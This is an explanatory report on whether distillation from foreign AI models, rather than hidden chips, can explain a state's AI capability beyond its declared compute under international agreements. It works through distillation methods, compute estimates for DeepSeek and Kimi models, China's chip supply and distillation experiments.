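# Distillation from foreign frontier models as an explanation for capability beyond a state's own compute

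## How compute, capability and distillation are connected

Training an advanced AI model takes a very large amount of computing power, or compute, and many proposals for international agreements on AI would limit it. Compute is a practical thing to limit because AI chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, and a building full of them uses a lot of power and gives off heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names two violations that such an agreement would have to detect: training runs above an agreed size and data centres that break agreed limits. Satellite images, electricity and customs records, and whistleblowers could help to find them.

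Suppose that a state signs an agreement of this kind and declares its chips and training runs. One of its laboratories then releases a model that performs better than the declared compute would predict. This surplus is unexplained capability, the part of a model's performance that its developer's known compute does not predict. An observer abroad may suspect hidden compute, meaning chips or training runs that the state has not declared and observers have not counted. But the laboratory may have used distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If a foreign company developed that other model, the surplus comes from compute used outside the laboratory, which an agreement on the state's own chips would not cover.

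Both explanations are plausible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, concludes that outsiders could find most unconcealed facilities with computing power equivalent to about 10,000 or more H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. If a state tried to hide its facilities, outsiders could not rule out ones equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

### Training compute and what it predicts

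Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer spends on training a model. For a standard language model a simple approximation gives it:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The six comes from counting. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs roughly twice as much again. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, works through the case of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token. P then stands for the active ones.)

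An observer who does not know P or D can estimate compute from the hardware. The Commission's second formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The Commission puts an H100's peak at 989 trillion operations a second and assumes 50% utilisation. On those figures, 10,000 H100s, the smallest facility in the range that a state might hide, would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Wasil and colleagues give roughly 10²⁵ FLOP for the most powerful systems of 2024, so even this facility could train a system with about four times as much compute.

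More compute usually makes a model more capable because it allows a larger model, more training text or both. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* measures this on two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute beyond 10²⁴ FLOP. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, the rise is about 17 points, with much more scatter. Newer models also score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of compute.

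Training compute predicts capability only loosely, and the link has been getting weaker. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, the first and largest stage of training used 90 to 99% of a model's training compute. The size of that stage was then a fair guide to what the model could do, but later stages now matter more. Compute figures also differ in what they include. Epoch AI's own figures for training compute cover only the final run, and its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* notes that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, although the final run was smaller. Anyone comparing a state's declared compute with somebody else's trend line has to check that both count the same thing.

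Distillation is also only one of the honest ways for a laboratory to exceed the capability expected from its compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists three options for a laboratory short of compute: invent better methods, copy the methods of richer laboratories, or use those laboratories' models, which is distillation.

### The forms of distillation

Developers can use distillation at several points in training. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. Developers then train the base model to answer questions and carry out tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks and receives a reward for success. In each form of distillation below, the teacher is the model whose outputs the developer uses, and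 the student is the model in training.

**Matching probabilities.** *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes the original technique and applies it to image and speech recognition. A classifier gives a probability to every possible label, and even the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information. Given a photograph of a BMW, it might assign a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". A student model that learns to match all these probabilities gets much more information from each example than one that sees only the label "BMW", and can often be trained on much less data.

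The difficulty is that the informative probabilities may be minute, one in a million against one in a billion, and then they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flatten the distribution. If zᵢ is the teacher's raw score for label i, its probability becomes

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it brings the small probabilities up to a size that the student can learn from. The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to 1 afterwards. Where the correct labels are known, a second term rewards the student for predicting those too.

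In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After a single correction for how rarely it predicted a 3, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

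The same method works for language models, except that the model predicts the next token instead of a label. But it requires the teacher's probabilities at every step, which in practice means having its weights, the parameters that make up the model. Companies sell access to their best models through an interface (an API) that takes in text and returns text, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most of these models do not expose the underlying scores. Even where the scores are available, the teacher and student may split text into different tokens, which makes it awkward to match their scores.

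Distillation now usually means fine-tuning a student model on a teacher model's answers, which requires only the teacher's text. A developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, collects the answers and fine-tunes the student on them. The main disadvantage compared with matching the teacher's probabilities is lower efficiency. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that sampled answers are an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so training on them has the same objective but uses noisier information.

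The most useful text is often the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Many American providers hide the trace for this reason, but CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that carefully built prompts can still extract it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without the reasoning behind them would be very hard to train on.

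A student model that learns by imitation is trained only on situations that arise in the teacher's answers. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no example of how to recover, and the error grows as the answer gets longer.

**Correcting the student's own attempts.** The remedy is to train the student on its own answers, with feedback from the teacher. In the version that Thinking Machines describes, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token. Training penalizes the student wherever it gave a token a much higher probability than the teacher did. Thinking Machines compares imitation to watching a grandmaster play, and this method to having a coach grade each of your moves. Here too, the developer needs the teacher's probabilities.

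Researchers have since built versions that do without them. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to tell the student's answers from those of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and rewarded the student for answers that this network scored highly. Their largest student scored 52.1 after distillation, against the teacher's 51.7. But the same student had scored 50.0 before any distillation, so the test barely separated the two models to begin with.

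*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a laboratory that can see only a teacher model's text may be able to do more than imitate its answers. For each problem, the method compares several of the teacher's answers with the student's current attempts and draws up between four and twelve weighted criteria. A checker that isn't told who wrote each attempt then scores it against the criteria, and the weighted share it meets becomes its reward. A student with four billion parameters started at 24% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised its score to 27%, token-by-token correction to 48%, and the text-only criteria to 63%. The researchers had switched off the student's reasoning mode, so some of this gain may be recovered ability rather than new ability. The comparison also covered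 only mathematics. In separate tests on science, medicine and instruction following, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the method raised the student's scores by less than two points.

**Grading during reinforcement learning.** In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the teacher acted as a grader, writing the criteria and doing the checking. A simpler method is to ask the teacher whether each of the student's attempts succeeded. CNAS counts this among the main uses of American models and argues that it matters most on long tasks, such as moving a whole codebase into another programming language, where only a very capable model can tell success from failure. Lambert disagrees about its importance. He writes that model graders are messy and that no laboratory could afford to run the strongest models over the enormous number of attempts that reinforcement learning requires. His cost argument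 seems strong for full-scale training, but it has less force for a small run or for a developer that uses the teacher's verdicts to train its own cheaper grader.

| Form | What the developer needs from the teacher | Possible through a text-only interface? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for every token, in practice the weights | No |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Written answers | Yes |
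| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | The written working as well | Only if the provider shows it or the developer extracts it |
| Correcting attempts token by token | Probabilities for the tokens the student wrote | No |
| Correcting attempts by comparison or criteria | Written answers, sometimes written verdicts | Yes |
| Grading in reinforcement learning | Written verdicts or scores | Yes, at a cost for every attempt |

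None of these forms of distillation copies a model. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes distillation in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) as a way to speed up or skip parts of a longer process. The student model's developer still needs a base model and has to train it. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to outsource. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, explains that most of its compute goes to generating attempts, which have to come from the student model itself.

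### Ordinary distillation and distillation that breaks a provider's terms

Most distillation is unremarkable. Toner notes that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics routinely train on the outputs of commercial systems, and OpenAI has sold tools for distillation. But the large American providers' terms of service forbid using their outputs to build a competing model. The providers also bar users in some countries altogether, and they have accused several Chinese laboratories of breaking these rules. CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised extraction at scale on behalf of a foreign adversary.

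Whether the developer had permission makes no difference to the student's weights, but it changes the evidence available to an observer. A laboratory that breaks a provider's terms has a motive to hide it, while the provider has account records and a motive to publish them. A laboratory that distils from a model with openly released weights may break no rule and leave no record with anyone, and it can use every form of distillation in the table. Its teacher is not necessarily worse, either. Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to get good results from the strongest models, and that a smaller model often teaches better.

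### Imitation and concealment

A student model's declared compute can be accurate and still be a poor measure of the compute behind its abilities. Training a hypothetical teacher with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Generating 100 billion tokens of answers for a student, at about two operations per parameter per token, would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 600 times less. Under the European Commission's counting rules, the student's developer would have to include the compute used to generate the answers, because they are private training data, but could leave out the teacher's training, because the rules exempt the training of a parent model used in distillation. That exemption may be sensible for regulating products, but it means that an observer trying to infer a state's chips from its models cannot rely on declared compute to include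 the teacher's training.

This gap can mislead observers in two ways. If a laboratory distills a foreign model by training on its answers, and its own model does surprisingly well, observers may suspect a secret training run that never took place. The false accusation could damage an agreement that the state was keeping. Observers may also miss a real violation if a state trains a surprisingly good model on undeclared chips and they accept distillation as the innocent explanation.

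Proof of distillation does not rule out uncounted compute, because a laboratory can use both. It might fine-tune a student on a foreign model's reasoning traces and then run reinforcement learning on chips that nobody has counted. The foreign provider's complaint about the traces would be accurate, but it would not show whether the laboratory had also used those chips. An observer therefore needs to compare the capability that known compute leaves unexplained with the amount that distillation could plausibly have supplied.

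## Compute estimates: how much capability is left unexplained

An observer can put a number on unexplained capability by estimating the compute that a model this good would normally need and the compute that its developer had for training it. The gap is the logarithm of their ratio:

gap = log₁₀(expected compute ÷ available compute)

A gap of 0 means known compute accounts for the model's performance. A gap of 1 means the model performs as though it had ten times that compute, and a negative gap means it performs worse than expected for its compute.

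### How observers estimate each side

An observer can estimate available compute by multiplying parameters by training tokens, or chips by running time. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, recommends the first method where the details are public, because the second usually requires a guess at chip utilisation, which is typically between 30 and 50% in large training runs.

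Expected compute is harder to estimate. The quick way is to find a model of similar ability whose compute is known. A more systematic way is to plot many models' scores on each benchmark against their known compute, fit a curve, and read off the compute that corresponds to the new model's scores. Epoch AI suggests fitting the curve to models of similar algorithmic efficiency. If the reference models were old, almost any new model would look surprisingly capable for its compute.

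Some published compute figures are estimated from benchmark scores because the developer disclosed so little. If an observer uses one of these figures as the available compute, both sides of the ratio come from the same scores, and the gap will be close to zero whatever the developer did. Epoch AI labels such figures so that analysts can leave them out.

### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its figure for o1, which it calls a speculative guesstimate, is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, an earlier model, and added relatively little compute afterwards. If R1 should have needed as much compute as o1, the gap is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.

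Suppose that each estimate may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. On the logarithmic scale, that is an error of about 0.48 on each side. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.48² + 0.48²) ≈ 0.67

The gap is then 1 ± 0.67 orders of magnitude, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 47. R1's capability would need little explanation if the ratio were near 2, but it would be one of the most unusual results in the field if the ratio were near 47.

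The o1 estimate is probably uncertain by more than a factor of three. In Epoch AI's database, "Confident" means within a factor of three, "Likely" within ten and "Speculative" within 31, each with 90% confidence. Epoch gives GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. If the o1 estimate is also "Speculative" and the R1 estimate is "Confident", the ratio could lie anywhere from about 0.3 to 370. At the lower end, R1 would have used more compute than o1, leaving no excess capability to explain.

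Treating a model that comes close to o1 as if it had matched it also overstates the compute it should have needed. On GPQA Diamond, if each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, a student that scores four points below its comparison model should have needed only about half as much compute as that model. No such correction applies on a benchmark where the two models tie, so the amount of capability left unexplained depends partly on which benchmark the observer picks.

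### What the $5.6 million covers

Many people first heard of DeepSeek through a much cruder measure, a training cost of about $5.6 million. The figure is for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which the company built R1. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, explained in written testimony to the US House science committee that it was calculated by multiplying chip-hours by an estimated rental price of $2 an hour. The exact total, $5.576 million, therefore represents 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls.

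The GPU-hours are more useful to an observer than the dollar cost. If an H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100 and ran at 40% utilisation, those hours come to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate for R1. The cost is low but about right for a run of that size at that rental rate, and these figures give no reason to suspect unreported chips.

As Allen points out, DeepSeek's training cost figure covers only the final, successful run, so people were wrong to compare it with the whole budget of an American laboratory. It leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments and the chips used to answer users' questions. Because it is based on a rental rate, it also leaves out what DeepSeek paid to buy hardware. It excludes salaries as well.

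The missing experiments use a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares the disclosed compute spending of two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the estimated cost of their models' final runs. The final runs made up less than half of the spending at both companies. Some of the rest pays for developing the methods that make final runs cheap. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required has doubled every year.

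The number of chips DeepSeek held is also disputed. The company said it used about 2,000 H800s for V3, enough to supply the GPU hours in its reported cost in 58 days. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated a similar total, but for a mix of Nvidia chips that included weaker models made for China. Nvidia said DeepSeek's compute complied with export controls.

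These claims can all be true, because a company may own many more chips than it uses for one run. But the size of the gap depends on which claim is used. If 50,000 chips had all worked at the pace of the V3 run for the same 58 days, they would have performed about 10²⁶ operations. Using that figure as the available compute would lower R1's gap from 1 to −0.4. An observer has to state whether "available" means the compute a developer reports for the model or the compute it could have used.

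In September 2026 three US agencies said the $5.6 million also excludes the cost of data that DeepSeek acquired through malicious distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the advisory's allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Even if the agencies are right, including the data would raise the total only modestly. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens of a teacher model's answers would cost $1 million.

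### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

Observers mostly have to calculate the training compute of the leading Chinese models of 2026 themselves. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives the active parameters and training tokens of two models, the large V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, disclosed both numbers for its 2025 model in *Kimi K2* (2025). Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese guide to how Moonshot trained that model's successor, Kimi K3, gives 104.2 billion active parameters but notes that Moonshot has not published the number of tokens, chips or chip-hours. The two rows for K3 below use token counts from the other models.

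| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (6 × P × D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K3, if it used K2's token count | 104.2 billion | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
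| Kimi K3, if it used V4-Pro's token count | 104.2 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

These figures cover only the first stage of training. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, and distilled them into a single model. The specialists were teachers too, but they ran on DeepSeek's own chips, so a full count of its compute should include them. Outsiders can check the parameter count used in these figures when a model's weights are open, but they have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens.

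Expected compute is the less certain side of the comparison, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the training compute of their models. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro at its highest effort beats OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks, and that V4-Flash roughly equals it. If GPT-5.2 took only the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP guessed for o1, the gap would be about 0.6 orders of magnitude for V4-Pro and 1.2 for V4-Flash. If it took ten times as much, each gap would grow by 1.

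According to the same report, the smaller V4-Flash keeps up with V4-Pro on reasoning when it has a larger thinking budget, meaning that it writes more working before it answers. This is an innocent explanation for part of V4-Flash's gap, because the extra working uses compute when the model runs, which no count of training compute includes. Observers should therefore compare models at similar thinking budgets, or the gap will include compute that the developer used after training and never hid.

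Kimi K3 is closer to the leading American models. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* quotes its score on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis as 57.1, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no compute estimate for either American model, so these scores cannot be converted into a compute gap. An observer can still ask whether Moonshot had enough chips for the training run it describes.

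Moonshot seems to have had enough compute for K3's final training run without a hidden cluster. Wallstreetcn estimates that Moonshot has several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but no large stock of Nvidia's newer systems. James (2026), in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*, thinks Moonshot's disclosures point to export-grade Nvidia chips and an unnamed second supplier. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s would take two to four months to supply the compute in the two K3 estimates above.

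A developer's own parameter and token counts imply a number of training operations, which can be compared with the number its known chips could perform. This check is less ambitious than estimating the gap between a model's capability and its compute, but a failed check may be better evidence of hidden compute. If the counts imply more operations than the known chips could perform, the developer must have used other chips, whereas a model can be too good for its compute for many reasons. A dishonest developer could pass the check by understating the token count, though the model would then look even more surprising for its compute.

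### What is known of China's chips

The supply of chips limits how much hidden compute a state could have, but for China the limit is loose. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without rules that make sellers identify their customers. Outside estimates convert chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, which ignores differences in memory and software.

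The best-documented site is Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate roughly how much heat each building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips, and they identified which towers were running by their blurred fan blades. They then used Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a four-month delay, to infer which chips had probably gone into each building.

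The result is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 7% of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so even a careful estimate of a known building with good roof images has a fourfold range. Horinger is also growing, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to a projected 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It may not be China's largest site, since Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another in the same region at 123,000.

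Estimates of national totals vary more. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 25 times less compute than Nvidia. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites a wider gap. The Institute for Progress, its source, estimates Huawei's 2026 output as equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, against 6.89 million for the United States. These figures leave out the Nvidia chips China has imported. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the overall American compute advantage at about nine to one.

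The uncertainty matters more than the ratio to an observer looking for hidden compute. A B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so estimates of Huawei's output in one year span about 245,000 H100-equivalents, or three times the present capacity of Horinger. A hidden run needs much less compute than that. DeepSeek would have needed another 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to close the gap between R1 and o1. That would take about three and a half months at 40% utilisation on 10,000 H100s, a cluster small enough that a state might hide it.

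The limit is somewhat tighter for two reasons. First, chips that run models well may train them poorly. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that DeepSeek tried to train V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the model significantly. DeepSeek now plans a cluster of at least 160,000 newer Ascend chips, but TechNode (2026) reports that the company has no current plans to train on them. Second, Huawei's output depends on its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. This rules out a secret rival to the whole American industry, but a secret cluster of 10,000 chips remains possible.

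Rented chips also weaken the limit. A Chinese laboratory can rent compute through the cloud, possibly in another country, and counts of China's own supply would not include those chips.

### The compute that belongs to the teacher

Even a perfect count of the developer's chips would omit the compute used to train any other model whose answers it learned from. Epoch AI's database includes the compute of a pre-trained base model that a developer uses as a component, so the total for a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's open Qwen model includes Qwen's compute. If a company instead fine-tunes its own base model on the answers of Anthropic's Claude, the total includes none of Claude's compute, because Claude is not part of the new model. The answers enter the formula only as a number of tokens, and each token counts the same as one copied from a web forum.

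Adding the teacher's whole training run to the student's total would not fix this. Suppose for illustration that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on o1's answers. Counting all of o1's compute would raise R1's total to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and close the gap, even if DeepSeek had used only a hundred answers. The relevant quantity is the extra compute the student would have needed to reach the same ability without its teacher, and no accounting record contains it.

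This method can therefore measure only the size of the gap, not its cause. For R1, a gap of 1 is equally consistent with heavy distillation from a foreign model and with a secret run on 10,000 H100s. It is also consistent with better methods. Wallstreetcn credits Kimi K3's design with a nearly 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency, which alone would account for 0.4 on this scale. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI notes that some used several times less compute.

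Copying an idea can have a similar effect without using the original model's outputs. Epoch AI's example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, a small academic team that knew its general design but not the details had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, with about half the compute. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard test, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. An observer who knew only the scores and the reported compute could not have told whether the team had copied outputs, borrowed ideas or used more chips than it reported.

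## Experiments: how much training compute distillation saves

Researchers who know the teacher, the student and the training examples can measure how much the teacher's answers added. They can't learn this from an outside estimate of a laboratory's compute. Experiments from 2023 suggested that distillation added very little, but results by 2025 suggested that it added much more.

### Imitating ChatGPT

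In 2023 many developers believed they could cheaply match ChatGPT by fine-tuning an open model on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, many of them from conversations users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

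On benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and general academic subjects, however, the students did no better than their base models, and some scores fell as the researchers added more data. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy. When asked about a reinforcement learning technique, one student gave an answer that was structured much like ChatGPT's but completely wrong in content.

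Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. A student model trained on these quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Larger base models also did steadily better in all the evaluations. The researchers argued that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than its imitators, and that an imitation dataset a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data could not make up the difference.

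### Training on reasoning traces

DeepSeek-R1 often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, whereas ChatGPT's answers in 2023 came without reasoning traces. DeepSeek used this reasoning to train other companies' models. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems for which it kept only correct solutions. It then fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama families on these examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

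In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried distillation with only 1,000 examples. They gathered 59,000 questions, used one of Google's Gemini models to generate a reasoning trace for each, and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with 32 billion parameters.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
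| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1 student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1 student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| s1, 32 billion, 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
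| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The largest Qwen student, trained on 800,000 examples, came within ten points of R1 on all three tests. With 1,000 examples, s1 solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 8 for the chat model. That was about half of the Qwen student's gain over the chat model on AIME.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model's pre-training data already contained a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning only activated the ability. Two of their results fit this explanation. Their automatic grader judged only 54% of the 1,000 solutions correct, so the student cannot have been learning mainly from right answers. And when they trained on all 59,000 examples, using more than 50 times the compute, the student solved just one more AIME problem. If this explanation is right, the 2025 results are compatible with those of Gudibande and colleagues, because brief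 fine-tuning can teach a model to use the knowledge it gained in pre-training but does not add much, and the base models of 2025 had far more knowledge to use than earlier ones.

Part of the gain also comes from compute the student uses after training. When Muennighoff and colleagues stopped s1 from finishing its reasoning and added the word "Wait", its AIME score rose from 50.0 to 56.7 without further training. All the reasoning models in the table have some of this advantage over the ordinary chat models, because they write much more before they answer.

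DeepSeek's reinforcement learning experiment is the best available test of what the teacher contributed. The company trained Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems, with no examples from R1. The resulting model also reasons at length, but scored 25.6 points below the distilled student on AIME and 7.1 points below on GPQA Diamond. The result reflects one laboratory's training recipe, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

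### What a distillation run costs

The approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives the cost of fine-tuning a student with 32 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of a teacher's output:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) puts the pre-training data for that family at 18 trillion tokens. The base model therefore cost about

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

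Distillation adds about 0.02% to this. DeepSeek's actual run was somewhat larger, because the student trained two or three times on 4.3 billion tokens of examples. That makes 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, still less than 0.1% of the base model's compute. At 40% utilisation, one server with eight H100s could finish the job in about nine days, so inspectors looking for large data centres would not notice it.

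The 0.02% covers only the last step and excludes the compute used to train the base model. DeepSeek could start from Qwen2.5 because Alibaba had released the weights. A laboratory that wants a student larger or better than any open model has to train the base model itself. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fully open 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, took 56 days on up to 1,024 H100s, with 47 days spent on the base model and 9 on everything after it.

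Distillation also saves little compute by replacing reinforcement learning, at least at the scale of these experiments. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-32B used 512 attempts per step, or about 5 million over 10,000 steps. Even if every attempt had reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, generating and training on them would have taken about 4 × 10²² FLOP, just over 1% of the compute used to train the base model. R1's own reasoning training took 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. Distillation saves more compute indirectly, because it can raise a student to a level that would otherwise require a bigger base model, and most of the compute went into training the base model.

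### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this saving more systematically. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned to match the teacher's probabilities from the beginning of pre-training. The researchers measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token of ordinary text, and fitted this formula to the results:

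Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/Nₛ^α + B/Dₛ^β)^γ

Lₛ is the student's loss and Lₜ is the teacher's. Nₛ is the student's number of parameters, and Dₛ is the number of tokens it trains on with the teacher. L₀ is the loss the student would have reached on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the data. The formula predicted students' losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used in the fit.

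The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus an error from imperfect imitation. The final bracket shows that this error shrinks as the student gets larger or trains longer. The teacher's size and training data do not appear separately because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the imitation error. The student gains overall up to a point, after which the teacher's predictions become so hard to reproduce that improving the teacher further makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on how well the two models can learn, which is only partly a matter of their relative size.

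Distillation beat ordinary training only when the student's training data or compute was below a threshold, which rises with the size of the student, and the teacher already existed or had uses beyond training that student. Above the threshold, ordinary training always caught up, because it learns from the text directly and does not inherit the teacher's errors. When Busbridge and colleagues counted all of the teacher's compute toward a single student, ordinary training always gave the better model for the same total compute.

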